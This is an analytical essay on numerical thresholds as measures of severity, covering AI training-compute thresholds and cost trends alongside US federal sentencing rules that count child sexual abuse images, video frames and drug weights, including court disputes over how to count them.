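# Quantity thresholds as measures of severity in AI regulation when generation is nearly free

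## How a quantity comes to stand for seriousness, and what happens when the unit gets cheap

A quantity threshold is a legal rule that attaches a consequence to a number, such as grams of a drug, images on a hard drive, monthly users of a website or arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Such rules appear in nearly every field of law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, gives two examples. A US business with less than $500,000 in annual revenue is exempt from certain record-keeping duties under federal labor law, and a US bank with $250 billion in assets faces heightened scrutiny by the Federal Reserve. The number usually stands for something lawmakers care about more, such as how guilty an offender is or how dangerous a product may become. They can't measure those things directly, so they count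 something related to them.

A quantity threshold works as long as the number tracks the seriousness it stands for. Technology can weaken that connection while the text of the law stays the same. The counted unit may become so cheap that people accumulate large numbers of it with little effort, or each unit may do more harm than it did when the legislature chose the number. American courts have sentenced people by drug weight and image count for decades. AI law adopted numerical thresholds in 2023, in a field where each additional operation or generated image costs less every year.

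### Why lawmakers count

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the 65-mile-per-hour speed limit as an example of a rule, because speed alone determines whether a driver broke it. "Drive at a reasonable speed" would be a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the judge who later evaluates what they did. People are more likely to comply with a rule when they can work out at little cost how it applies to something they are planning. But rules fit some cases poorly. The speed limit prohibits driving at 70 on an empty road but allows driving at 60 in thick fog.

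A numerical threshold can also let people find out early whether a rule applies to them. An AI developer has to budget for computing, so it can estimate before training starts how much a model will need. Test results exist only after training, and evidence of the model's effect on the public only after release. *The California Report* points out that a legislature can hardly require a company to handle training data carefully if the company learns only after release that the law applies to it.

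Outsiders can check some counts, too. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a company renting out computers can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's model or data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing regimes still rely on figures that developers report themselves.

In criminal law, the appeal of quantity thresholds is equal treatment. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Appendix B Part II* (2025), a history by the agency that writes the federal sentencing guidelines, records that Congress wanted similar sentences for similar offenses by similar offenders, and different sentences for conduct of different severity. Thresholds treat similar offenses alike almost automatically, because sentencing starts at the same point for two people with the same weight of the same drug, but they distinguish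 more serious conduct from less serious conduct only if weight tracks severity.

### Proxies and direct measures

A proxy is a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for one that is hard to measure. In the drug law of 1986, Congress used drug weight as a proxy for a person's rank in the drug trade. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the law used threshold quantities to measure "substantial involvement" in trafficking, with at least ten years in prison for major traffickers and at least five for serious ones. The Commission's 2002 testimony cites the House report, which described serious traffickers as "the managers of the retail traffic", who filled bags and vials in substantial street quantities, and major traffickers as manufacturers or heads of organizations.

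The same statutes contain a direct measure of harm. If someone dies or suffers serious bodily injury from a drug in one of the two most restricted classes, the minimum sentence is 20 years whatever the quantity, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Drug Offenses* (2026) explains. To apply this minimum, prosecutors must also prove that the death or injury would not have happened without the drug. A direct measure applies only after the harm has occurred, so it is a poor tool for a regulator who wants to prevent it.

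Training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model, is only indirectly linked to harm. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute correlates with lower loss (a model's error on the task it trains on), lower loss with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with more risk. Because these correlations are imperfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", but they still prefer it as a first screen because closer proxies are much harder to measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes the same trade-off for statistics on how people use a model after release, which may capture risk well but may be difficult to collect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. It acknowledges that this definition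 also has problems, and that thresholds of computing power, revenue or spending are more common in regulation.

The harm a bad proxy does depends on what happens once a quantity crosses the threshold. A filter is a threshold that only decides who gets a closer look. A graded table is a series of thresholds in which larger quantities bring heavier consequences. The compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act is closer to a filter. Crossing it creates a presumption of "systemic risk", which the developer may rebut, and duties to notify, test and mitigate. US sentencing uses a graded table for drugs, in which the weight itself affects the recommended sentence. Heim and Koessler propose that cruder proxies should trigger cheaper and less final requirements. On that principle, a graded table of prison terms needs a far better proxy than a filter does.

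### Federal sentencing in brief

Congress created the Sentencing Commission in 1984, and the first guidelines followed in 1987. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026), the judge first determines an offense level from 1 to 43, which reflects the crime and how the defendant committed it, and then one of six criminal history categories. A grid of 258 boxes gives a sentencing range in months for each combination. For example, a person at level 20 with little or no record has a range of 33 to 41 months, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's overview (2025).

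Adding six levels nearly doubles a sentence. For the same person, the sentencing range starts at 63 months at level 26, 121 at level 32 and 235 at level 38. A table that adds levels as a count rises therefore multiplies prison time. The count can sometimes measure harm almost directly, as a victim's loss does in fraud cases. Under the 2025 guidelines, a $7,000 fraud loss added two levels and a $45,000 loss added six.

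The federal sentencing guidelines have been advisory since the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* in 2005. Judges must consult them but may sentence outside the recommended range. The Congressional Research Service reports that judges varied from the range in about 33% of sentences in 2024. *United States of America v. Malachi Mathias Moon Seals* (Tymkovich, 2026), a federal appeals opinion, describes a man who had threatened members of Congress. He was at offense level 20 in the lowest criminal history category, and the trial judge gave him probation instead of the recommended 33 to 41 months in prison.

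Mandatory minimums leave much less room. These are the shortest prison terms that a statute allows a judge to impose, and drug weight often triggers them: 500 grams of cocaine brings five years and 5 kilograms brings ten. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Mandatory Minimum Penalties*, on fiscal year 2025, counts 13,926 cases with such a penalty among 66,662, or 21%, and 68% of them were drug trafficking cases. A third of the defendants concerned got relief, mostly by helping the government or through an exception known as the safety valve. Those without relief received 158 months on average, against 28 months for people whose offense carried no minimum. (Much of that gap presumably reflects worse crimes, so it does not measure the effect of the minimum by itself.)

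The Commission can amend its own tables, but changing a weight in a statute requires Congress to pass another law. Under the procedure in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026), the Commission's changes take effect automatically, generally on November 1, unless Congress acts to the contrary.

### What a FLOP is

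Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, an enormous set of numbers, as a computer processes a large body of data. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication. The term here always refers to a total number of operations, while processor speed is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second in a common number format. In a week at that rate, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

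The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, used 10²⁶ for most models. Reaching 10²⁵ would take about 53,000 A100 GPUs running for a week at full rated speed, or roughly a thousand running for a year. Heim and Koessler put the 2024 price at about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶. Their estimate covers only the computing for the final large training run and assumes what they call an optimistic rental rate.

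### Two ways a fixed line drifts

Suppose an actor puts in effort *E*, which could be money, hours or exposure to arrest, and each unit of the counted thing takes effort *c*. The actor ends up with

*Q* = *E*/*c*

units. Crossing a threshold *T* then takes effort *cT*. A legislature that picks *T* is also picking a level of effort, whether or not it thinks of the matter that way. If *c* later falls to a hundredth of its old value, so does the effort needed to cross. People may be trying no harder than before, yet the line has slid down through the population until nearly everyone is above it. This is saturation, the state in which crossing the line no longer tells cases apart.

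The second drift is a change in the harm each unit does. Suppose each unit does harm *h*, so that a case of *Q* units does *hQ* in total, and a case is serious when its total harm reaches *H*. A case then becomes serious at *H*/*h* units, and suppose the legislature set the threshold *T* at that number. If *h* later doubles, a case becomes serious at only *T*/2 units, and the threshold is under-inclusive because it misses every serious case between *T*/2 and *T*.

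Training AI has become cheaper through improvements in both hardware and algorithms. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models hardware as determining how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms as determining how much performance those operations yield, which is called algorithmic efficiency. The number of operations per dollar on machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together these gains cut the cost of training one standard image classifier from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

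Pilz and colleagues mostly treat the gains from cheaper hardware and better algorithms as one, because they want to know who can afford which level of performance. They find an "access effect" (more actors can reach a given performance) and a "performance effect" (each actor gets more for the same money). A legal threshold requires separating the two gains because it is set in operations, which hardware provides and algorithms turn into performance. Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of reaching the threshold, while better algorithms improve what a model trained with that much compute can do. If the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, then after three years a model trained with a sixteenth of the threshold compute would match one trained exactly at the threshold today. That rate comes from image classifiers, so the example illustrates the mechanism but is not an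 estimate for today's general-purpose models.

Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper computing brings more developers over a compute threshold without making a model at that threshold any riskier. That is a reason to raise the threshold if the burden on small developers grows too large. Better algorithms do make a model at the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it, but the threshold would then apply to start-ups and academics.

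When units become easier to produce, the effect on a threshold depends on what the count stood for. If it stood for harm and each unit still does the same harm, the count remains good evidence, because more people cross the threshold only when more people are doing that much harm. If it stood for effort, commitment or rank, as drug weight did for Congress in 1986, a high count is no longer good evidence of them. Many thresholds stand for both, so a count that nearly everyone reaches can still be an accurate measure of the harm but a misleading measure of the person.

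A table with several thresholds works for longer than a single threshold, but not indefinitely. If each threshold is ten times the one below it, as with the five-year and ten-year cocaine weights, someone who puts in the same effort moves up one step when each unit takes a tenth of the effort to produce. The ranking holds until people reach the top step. That step has no upper limit, so everyone ends up there as the effort per unit keeps falling.

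### An invented example

In a made-up example, 200 of 1,000 cases are serious. At first, 80% of the serious cases and 10% of the minor ones cross the threshold. After the unit gets cheap, 98% of the serious cases and 90% of the minor ones cross it.

| | Serious cases above the line | Minor cases above the line | Chance that a case above the line is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 160/240 = 67% |
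| After | 196 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 196/916 = 21% |

Someone who knew nothing about a case would put the chance that it is serious at 20%. Before the change, learning that the case had crossed the line raised that figure to 67%. After the change, learning this raises it only to 21%, because serious cases go from being 8 times as likely as other cases to cross the line to about 1.09 times as likely. The threshold now catches a larger share of the serious cases, so an official who tracked only that share would see an improvement.

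When the threshold is used as a filter, a regulator now receives 916 files instead of 240, and only 36 of the additional files are serious cases. This is much more work, but the regulator can still separate the serious cases from the minor ones by examining the files. When the threshold is part of a graded penalty table, 720 minor offenders receive the increase that 80 used to receive.

Under-inclusion, by contrast, shows up mainly below the threshold. Suppose the unit cost stays at its old level but harm per unit rises, so that serious actors need fewer units and only 30% of them cross. There are now 60 serious and 80 minor cases above the threshold, so a case above it has a 43% chance of being serious. The number of serious cases below it has risen from 40 to 140, which is the bigger problem. This is especially bad for a filter, because nobody examines what it lets through. A sentencing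 judge at least sees every defendant and can go above the recommended range.

### What the simple model leaves out

The derivation assumes that effort stays fixed, but effort in AI has grown rapidly. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, while operations per dollar have doubled every 2.1 years, which accounts for only a 1.4-fold increase a year. Heim and Koessler attribute the growth in compute largely to rising investment. Much of the increase in the number of models above compute thresholds therefore comes from developers spending more, and would have happened even if prices had not fallen.

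The example also assumes that the mix of serious and minor cases stays the same. When a unit becomes easier to produce, new people start producing it, and many of them may be minor cases. If the number of minor cases doubled to 1,600 and 90% of them still crossed the threshold, the chance that a case above the threshold was serious would drop from 21% to 12%.

The most important fact omitted so far is that people know where the line is. One reason to use a number is that it gives people advance notice, but this lets them plan around the number as well as comply with it. Serious actors often have the most to gain from planning around it. Suppose half of the 160 serious actors above the original line trimmed their quantity to stay under it. That would leave 80 serious and 80 minor actors above the line, and the probability that an actor above it is serious would fall from 67% to 50% with no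 change in cost or harm.

How easily people can avoid a threshold by splitting up a quantity depends on whether the law adds the parts together. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's primer, courts may not combine the drug amounts from separate counts of conviction to reach a mandatory minimum, but the guidelines require them to add those amounts together. A seller can therefore stay below the statutory threshold by making several small deals, but this doesn't lower the guideline range.

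For AI, *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for matching the abilities of a frontier model, one among the most capable of its time, while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand a model, or use more compute when the model answers questions. Heim and Koessler are less worried about evasion because, they argue, less compute means a less capable model when the design and training method stay the same. Their argument holds for a developer who simply trains less, but it is much weaker for one who moves the compute to a stage that the law does not count.

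## Counting images in US federal sentencing

Federal sentencing guideline §2G2.2, which covers possessing, receiving or distributing child pornography, raises the offense level according to the number of images. ("Child pornography" is the statute's term; many investigators now say "child sexual abuse material.") A separate guideline covers production. Under §2G2.2, an offense gains 2 levels for 10 to 149 images, 3 for 150 to 299, 4 for 300 to 599, and 5 for 600 or more. Images have become nearly free since Congress chose those numbers in 2003, and the Sentencing Commission has twice studied the effect on sentences.

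The top step, for 600 or more images, adds years to the sentencing range. In the most common possession case of fiscal year 2019, the calculation began at level 18. The guideline added 2 levels for the victims' ages, 4 for the type of image, 2 for using a computer and 5 for the number of images, then subtracted 3 for accepting responsibility. The resulting level, 28, carries a range of 78 to 97 months for a person with little or no criminal record. Without the 5 levels for the image count, the range would be 46 to 57 months.

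### From containers to images

Congress wrote this table itself and added it to the guidelines through the PROTECT Act of 2003. *United States v. Robert Haggerty* (2024), an opinion from the Third Circuit federal appeals court, notes that the text had not changed since. It also quotes Congress's stated purpose of increasing penalties "based on the amount of child pornography involved in the offense."

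Before 2003, the possession guideline counted containers, adding two levels for ten or more books, magazines, films, video tapes or similar items, however many pictures each one held. That suited the trade of the 1980s, when, according to the Harvard Law Review note *When All Files Count the Same*, people exchanged magazines, photographs and disks in person or by mail. By 2003 people were swapping files over peer-to-peer networks, which connect users' computers directly, and a single disk could hold any number of pictures. Counting the pictures instead was a reasonable response. The first iPhone was still four years away and few people kept files in online storage, so a collection of 600 images probably still showed some persistence.

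### What the Commission measured

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021) updates the agency's 2012 report to Congress. For the earlier report, Commission staff reviewed the records of 1,654 people sentenced under the guideline in fiscal year 2010 and found other sex offenses, before or alongside the one in the case, for 35.1% of them. The Commission also reported that four of the guideline's six enhancements, which together add 13 levels, applied to the typical offender. It asked Congress for authority to revise the parts of the guideline that Congress had dictated, but Congress had not acted by 2021.

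The 2012 report relied mostly on outside research and court opinions to describe what people's collections contained. For the 2021 study, the staff took that information from the charging documents, plea agreements and presentence reports of 1,340 people sentenced in fiscal year 2019. Of these people, 77.2% reached the top step of the image table. About 95% received some increase for image count, so roughly 18% were on the three lower steps combined. The median collection had 4,265 images, seven times the number needed for the top step, and the largest had almost 3 million.

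The Commission calculated those totals by counting each video as 75 images, so 57 videos and no photographs would come to 4,275, slightly more than the median. The typical defendant may therefore have had far fewer separate files than the median count. The median converted count was 6,300 for the distribution group and 2,350 for the possession group, but nearly the same share of each group received an increase for image count under the table (97.0% and 95.4%, respectively).

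There is also a mathematical limit on what the top step can reveal. For any trait *A*,

P(*A* | top step) = P(*A* and top step) / P(top step) ≤ P(*A*) / 0.772.

Learning that a defendant is on the top step can therefore multiply the probability of any other fact about that defendant by at most 1.3. The 2021 study found other sex offenses, including earlier child pornography offenses, in the records of 48.0% of defendants. Knowing that a defendant was on the top step would raise the chance of finding such an offense in their record from 48% to at most 62%, and it would reach 62% only if every defendant with such a record had 600 or more images.

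The U.S. Sentencing Commission reports that the average guideline minimum rose from 98 months in fiscal year 2005 to 136 in 2019. It attributes the increase to enhancements that originally targeted more serious offenders but now apply to most. The image table is one of these enhancements. Another adds two levels for using a computer, and more than 95% of defendants received it in 2019, so it did little to distinguish among them. The average sentence imposed rose much less, from 91 to 103 months, because judges went below the guideline range in most cases.

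The guidelines were meant to ensure equal treatment, but judges did not all go below the guideline range by the same amount. In the study, 119 people convicted of possession had the same enhancements, final offense level (28) and criminal history category. Their sentences ranged from probation to 228 months, with an average of 47 months. Among the 190 people with the most common guideline calculation for distribution, sentences ranged from less than a month to 240 months.

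Some of that spread may be sensible. Two people with identical calculations can have done different things, and judges seem to respond to facts that the calculation leaves out. Across all 1,340 cases, people with another sex offense in their records received 134 months on average, compared with 71 for people who had no such offense and hadn't taken part in an online community devoted to this material. Only 46% of the 643 people with other sex offenses received a guideline or statutory increase aimed at that behavior. The guideline therefore did little to distinguish people by image count, and it often missed conduct that most people would consider worse.

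### The case for counting

There is a serious argument that the number of images should matter even when collecting them takes no effort. An image of a real child's abuse is just as harmful when it is easy to download. In *United States of America v. Hasson Julian Roberts* (2025), a Virginia case about a man with 140 files, seven victims submitted impact statements and claimed restitution for the continuing harm of his and other people's possession of the material. If the count measures harm to victims, then nearly all defendants have more than 600 images because nearly all of them now do that much harm. Long sentences for most defendants would then be correct, and judges who sentence below the guideline range would be mistaken.

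This is a good reason to punish the typical case severely, but it does not support this table. Someone with 600,000 images gets the same five levels as someone with 600. A legislature that believed harm kept growing with volume would add steps at the top. From 150 images on, each threshold is double the last. If that pattern continued, the median collection would add 7 levels instead of 5, and the largest would add 17. That would separate defendants again, but it would also raise recommended sentences that judges already consider too high in most cases.

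The number of images is also only a rough measure of the number of victims. In its commentary, the explanatory notes published with each guideline, the Commission suggests a higher sentence when the number of images greatly understates the number of children shown. A large series may also show only one child. Under restitution law, courts count the victims themselves. The defendant in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Karl Patrick Kluge* (2025) had more than 300 images and 150 videos. Thirteen people claimed restitution, and the trial court ordered him to pay each of them the statutory minimum of $3,000. Counting victims measures harm more directly than counting images, but it leaves out those who have not been identified or do not file a claim.

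Another defense of the table is that people with large collections do more to sustain the market. The Harvard note cites legal scholar Jelani Jefferson Exum's objection that the Commission never explained how each step corresponds to a larger contribution. The objection has become stronger as copying has become free. In the fiscal year 2010 data, the typical offender used a peer-to-peer program and was not doing it for money. Nobody pays for a thousandth file downloaded from such a network, and it is hard to see how the download would encourage production in the way that buying a magazine might have. Still, the Commission found that some members of online communities produced new images to gain access to other people's, so free exchange can also create demand.

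### What is one image?

"Image" turned out to be a poor unit for counting, and it can be hard to apply even to photographs. *When All Files Count the Same* explains that forensic software recovers some files from the device's ordinary file system and "carves" others out of areas that most users cannot open. A carved file may be something the user deleted or took trouble to hide, a temporary copy that a web browser saved automatically, or a remnant from a previous owner. The guideline does not distinguish between these, though the effort involved ranges from none to a good deal.

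Video is a much bigger problem because the table does not mention it. When the Commission asked for public comment in December 2003, federal defenders proposed counting a video as one item. The Justice Department thought that arbitrary, since it considered even a second of video more serious than a still. It noted that a minute of video at 24 frames per second contains 1,440 still images, but it thought counting them all was inappropriate and suggested a separate increase of two or three levels for video. The Commission rejected both proposals and wrote into its commentary that each video counts as 75 images. A judge may impose a higher sentence if a video runs substantially longer than five minutes.

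The Commission's explanation for 75 was that it lies "squarely in the middle" of the range that adds two levels. It doesn't. The midpoint of 10 and 150 is 80, and 75 is just half of 150. (The judge in *United States of America v. Hasson Julian Roberts* caught the mistake but gave the midpoint as 70.)

Robert Haggerty's sentencing range depended on how many images a video counts as. Haggerty, a 62-year-old with no earlier offenses, had 92 still images and 8 videos on one tablet. Counting each video as 75 images gives a total of 692 and adds five offense levels, while counting each as one gives 100 and adds two. The trial judge used 75 and arrived at level 32, with a range of 121 to 151 months, but imposed 96 months. Counting each video as one image would have lowered the range to 87 to 108 months.

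The calculation had left out a second tablet, which held one more video. According to prosecutors, that video ran for 311 seconds, and the eight on the first tablet ran for 313 seconds in total. Because the rule counts each video as 75 images, the single video counts as 75 images and the eight count as 600, even though the total footage is almost equal.

Three ways of counting are now in use. The table below gives the smallest collection, made up only of videos, that reaches each step.

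| Levels added | A video is 1 image | A video is 75 images | Each frame is 1 image (24 per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 videos | 1 video | 0.42 seconds |
| 3 | 150 videos | 2 videos | 6.25 seconds |
| 4 | 300 videos | 4 videos | 12.5 seconds |
| 5 | 600 videos | 8 videos | 25 seconds |

### Whether courts must accept 75

The legal dispute is over how much courts should defer to the Commission's commentary. For decades they treated it as binding unless it was plainly inconsistent with the guideline. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court set stricter conditions for accepting an agency's reading of its own rules. A court must first find that the rule is still genuinely ambiguous after using every ordinary tool of interpretation. The agency's reading must then be reasonable, and must be an official position that draws on the agency's expertise and reflects considered judgment.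 Several appeals courts have applied this test to the sentencing guidelines.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, upheld the rule that counts each video as 75 images in *United States v. Phillips* (2022). The majority found "image" ambiguous when applied to video and thought that both alternatives would produce disproportionate results. Counting a video as one image would ignore the many images it contains. Counting every frame would put almost anyone with a video on the top step, so the lower steps would have no purpose. The majority considered 75 a reasonable way to keep all four steps in use. Judge Joan Larsen agreed with the outcome but argued that "image" unambiguously means a still representation, which in a video is a frame.

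Two appeals courts have since adopted her view. Haggerty had argued that each of his videos was one image. The Third Circuit agreed with him that the 75-images rule deserved no deference, calling it a compromise and "not an exercise in interpretation." But it held that every frame counts and sent the case back for resentencing on that basis. Haggerty had appealed a total of 692 images. Prosecutors put the footage on his two tablets at 624 seconds, or 14,976 frames, so his total under the ruling is probably about 15,000. The judges acknowledged that their reading could produce unusually harsh sentences, but they regarded that as Congress's choice and noted that a sentencing judge could be more lenient in a particular case.

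The judge in *Roberts* went further toward the defendant's position than any appeals court had. Hasson Roberts had 13 pictures and 127 videos, which the judge counted as 140 images instead of the 9,538 that result from counting each video as 75. The judge noted that the statute lists a photograph, a film, a video and a picture together, each in the singular, as forms of the same thing. On this reading, Congress switched in 2003 from counting containers, such as tapes, to counting the items inside them, and a video is one item. The judge also thought it absurd that Congress would write a four-step table and intend 25 seconds of footage to reach the last step. Roberts's sentencing range fell from 97–120 months to 70–87 months, and he received 40 months.

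A few weeks later, in July 2025, the Eleventh Circuit chose frames, although several of its own unpublished decisions had accepted 75.

The frame rule is a defensible reading of the word "image," but it makes the count a worse measure of seriousness because even more defendants can reach the top step. Any clip longer than about three seconds counts as more than the 75 images previously assigned to a video. Among the 1,237 defendants in the 2021 study whose collections the Commission could total, 1,071 had at least one video, and most of those would need only 25 seconds of video to reach the top step. In one recent prosecution, five videos held more than 6,900 frames. The Third Circuit upheld the top step for a man with 73 videos on evidence that three of them contained 1,680 frames, or about 70 seconds of footage.

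Counting each video as one image has the opposite weakness. It would bring the lower steps back into use, but a two-hour recording would count the same as a single photograph, and anyone could lower the count by joining clips together. The 75-images rule falls between these two methods and has milder versions of both errors. None of the three methods measures how many children a collection shows or what its owner did to get it. The same limits would apply to AI-generated pictures, since the commentary already counts a computer-generated image as one image.

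Frame-counting also makes the sentence depend on a camera setting. In *Kluge*, prosecutors objected that a super-slow-motion camera records 1,000 frames per second, so a person with that version of a video would have about 40 times as many images as a person with the ordinary version. The judges answered that the first person does possess more material. They suggested multiplying the number of illegal seconds in a video by that video's own frame rate, whereas the judges in *Haggerty* had suggested multiplying by a standard 24. Taken literally, the two methods give different counts for ordinary phone footage. Ten seconds at 60 frames per second would count as 240 images in Philadelphia, under *Haggerty*, and add three levels, but would count as 600 in Miami, under *Kluge*, and add five.

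## Weighing drugs: carrier, purity and potency

A gram seems to be a better-defined unit than an image, since nobody disputes how heavy it is. But lawyers in drug cases dispute whether to weigh the drug alone or to include the paper, sugar or filler that comes with it. The answer can change a prison sentence by more than a decade.

Drug weight affects a federal sentence through both the sentencing guidelines and mandatory minimums. The Drug Quantity Table in the drug guideline, §2D1.1, sets a starting offense level between 6 and 38 based on the type and weight of the drug. For a methamphetamine mixture, 500 grams to 1.5 kilograms gives level 30 and 1.5 to 5 kilograms gives level 32, so roughly three times the weight adds about a quarter to the recommended sentence. The judge then adjusts the level for other facts, such as a gun or a minor role in the offense. The statute also sets mandatory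 minimums at two weights for each drug, the second ten times the first. Most of the thresholds below come from *Methamphetamine Trafficking Offenses in the Federal Criminal Justice System* (Tennyson, Reimer and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Sentencing Commission's staff. The LSD figures come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chapman v. United States* (1991).

| Drug | Five-year minimum | Ten-year minimum |
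|---|---|---|
| LSD | 1 g | 10 g |
| Methamphetamine, pure | 5 g | 50 g |
| Methamphetamine, mixture | 50 g | 500 g |
| Fentanyl | 40 g | 400 g |
| Heroin | 100 g | 1 kg |
| Crack cocaine | 28 g | 280 g |
| Powder cocaine | 500 g | 5 kg |

Except in the row for pure methamphetamine, these weights include whatever the drug is mixed with. In 1984 Congress tied penalties to the weight of the pure drug, but street sellers, who handle diluted drugs, then often got sentences that Congress considered too short. In 1986 Congress switched to the total weight of the mixture. The Supreme Court recounts this history in *Neal v. United States* (1996).

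### Paper, sugar and LSD

An average dose of LSD weighs 0.05 milligrams, too little to sell by itself. Dealers dissolve the drug, soak it into paper or gelatin, and cut the sheets into single-dose squares. Richard Chapman and two other men sold 1,000 doses on ten sheets of blotter paper. The LSD alone weighed about 50 milligrams, but with the paper it weighed 5.7 grams, well over the one gram that triggers the five-year minimum sentence. The trial court counted the paper and sentenced the men to 60, 63 and 96 months in prison.

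Their lawyers gave the U.S. Supreme Court a comparison of the guideline ranges for 100 doses on different carriers, which the Court reprinted in a footnote. The last column of this table follows from each carrier's weight and the one-gram threshold.

| Carrier | Weight of 100 doses | Offense level | Range in months | Doses needed for the five-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar cube | 227 g | 36 | 188–235 | 1 |
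| Blotter paper | 1.4 g | 26 | 63–78 | 72 |
| Gelatin capsule | 225 mg | 18 | 27–33 | 445 |
| None (pure LSD) | 5 mg | 12 | 10–16 | 20,000 |

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for seven justices, held that the paper counts toward the drug's weight. The statute covers a "mixture or substance containing a detectable amount" of LSD, and the crystals are mixed into the paper's fibers much as heroin is mixed into a cutting agent. Congress had written separate thresholds for pure methamphetamine and PCP, so it knew how to exclude the filler and had not done so for LSD. The majority also thought the scheme rational, because blotter paper makes LSD easier to carry, hide and sell, and weighing the whole sheet spares courts an argument over how much LSD a laboratory could extract. Dealers choose their own carrier, and since nearly all of them chose blotter paper, more weight would usually mean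 more doses.

That last point is roughly right, but the error is large. In four cases the justices cited, a dose on blotter paper weighed anywhere from 5.5 to 15.4 milligrams. One defendant had 472 doses on 7.3 grams of paper, so he had fewer than half of Chapman's doses and a heavier package. The comparison with heroin is weaker still. Filler gives a heroin dealer more grams to sell, while thicker paper gives an LSD dealer nothing, because buyers pay by the dose. (Chapman's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that the government had stipulated as much.)

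Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, quoting Judge Richard Posner's dissent in the appeals court. Posner wrote that Congress might as well have said, "if there is a carrier, weigh the carrier ..." A manufacturer caught with 19,999 pure doses would face no mandatory minimum, while someone who sold five doses on sugar cubes would face ten years. Another defendant, Stanley Marshall, had received 20 years for fewer than 12,000 doses of LSD. Posner noted that Marshall would have had to sell ten kilograms of heroin, or between one and two million doses, to get the same sentence.

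The U.S. Sentencing Commission later changed its own table through *Amendment 488*, from November 1993. The amendment requires courts to ignore the weight of the carrier and treat each dose on it as 0.4 milligrams of LSD, of which 0.05 milligrams is the drug and the rest is an allowance for the carrier. The weight used in the table now depends, in effect, on the number of doses.

Meirl Neal then asked the courts to apply the same method to the mandatory minimums. Neal had sold 11,456 doses of LSD on paper, which weighed 109.51 grams in all, and was serving 192 months. The per-dose rule reduced the weight to 4.58 grams and Neal's guideline range from 188–235 months to 70–87 months. But the statute sets a ten-year minimum for 10 grams or more. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Supreme Court held unanimously that *Chapman* still governed the statute and that only Congress could change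 it. Neal's sentence became 120 months, according to Quimbee's case brief, *Neal v. United States*, which was almost three years above the top of the new range. Courts therefore weigh the same sheet of paper in two ways, and in Neal's case the weight under the statute was about 24 times the weight under the guidelines.

### Purity as a sign of rank

For methamphetamine, Congress set separate thresholds for mixtures and for the pure drug, and a gram of the pure drug counts ten times as much as a gram of mixture. The higher penalty applies, so the pure weight decides the minimum whenever purity exceeds 10%. Sixty grams of untested powder counts as a mixture and brings a five-year minimum. If a laboratory finds that the powder is 98% pure, it contains 58.8 grams of pure methamphetamine, and the minimum is ten years. The guidelines use the same 10-to-1 ratio and add a third category, "Ice," for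 one form of the drug when it is at least 80% pure. The whole weight of Ice counts as pure.

The ratio was based on the theory that drugs get weaker on their way to the street. *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine* (Caulkins, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical cocaine market. If importers sell at 80% purity and each buyer down the chain doubles the bulk with filler, purity drops to 40%, 20% and then 10%, so a purity test shows how close the seller was to the source. Caulkins, who studies drug markets at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that even then purity is useful only where quantity does not already indicate the seller's position in the chain.

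When Congress set the methamphetamine penalties in 1988, average purity was seldom above 50%. According to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), it was 57.4% in 2003 and 97.2% in the first half of 2019. Tennyson and colleagues attribute the change largely to industrial-scale production in Mexico. In their random sample of 1,378 people sentenced in fiscal year 2022 for trafficking only methamphetamine, the drugs that laboratories had tested had a median purity of 98%, and two-thirds were at least 96% pure. Drugs from high-level suppliers averaged 95.2% pure and those from street dealers 91.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Caulkins likewise found that most of 62,835 DEA samples were pure enough to count as Ice, whether they weighed less than 10 grams or more than a kilogram.

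The legal categories no longer describe different products either. Methamphetamine sentenced as a "mixture" was 91.0% pure on average when a laboratory had tested it, and methamphetamine sentenced as pure came from material that was 92.6% pure. The category often depends on whether a laboratory tested the drugs and reported their purity to the court in time. Laboratories had tested the drugs in fewer than half of the mixture cases. Among the tested cases, the most common reason for still using the mixture category was that the lab report left out the purity, and in another 13% the results did not reach the court in time. Testing rates ranged from 58.0% of cases in the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, to 85.6% in the Ninth, on the West Coast.

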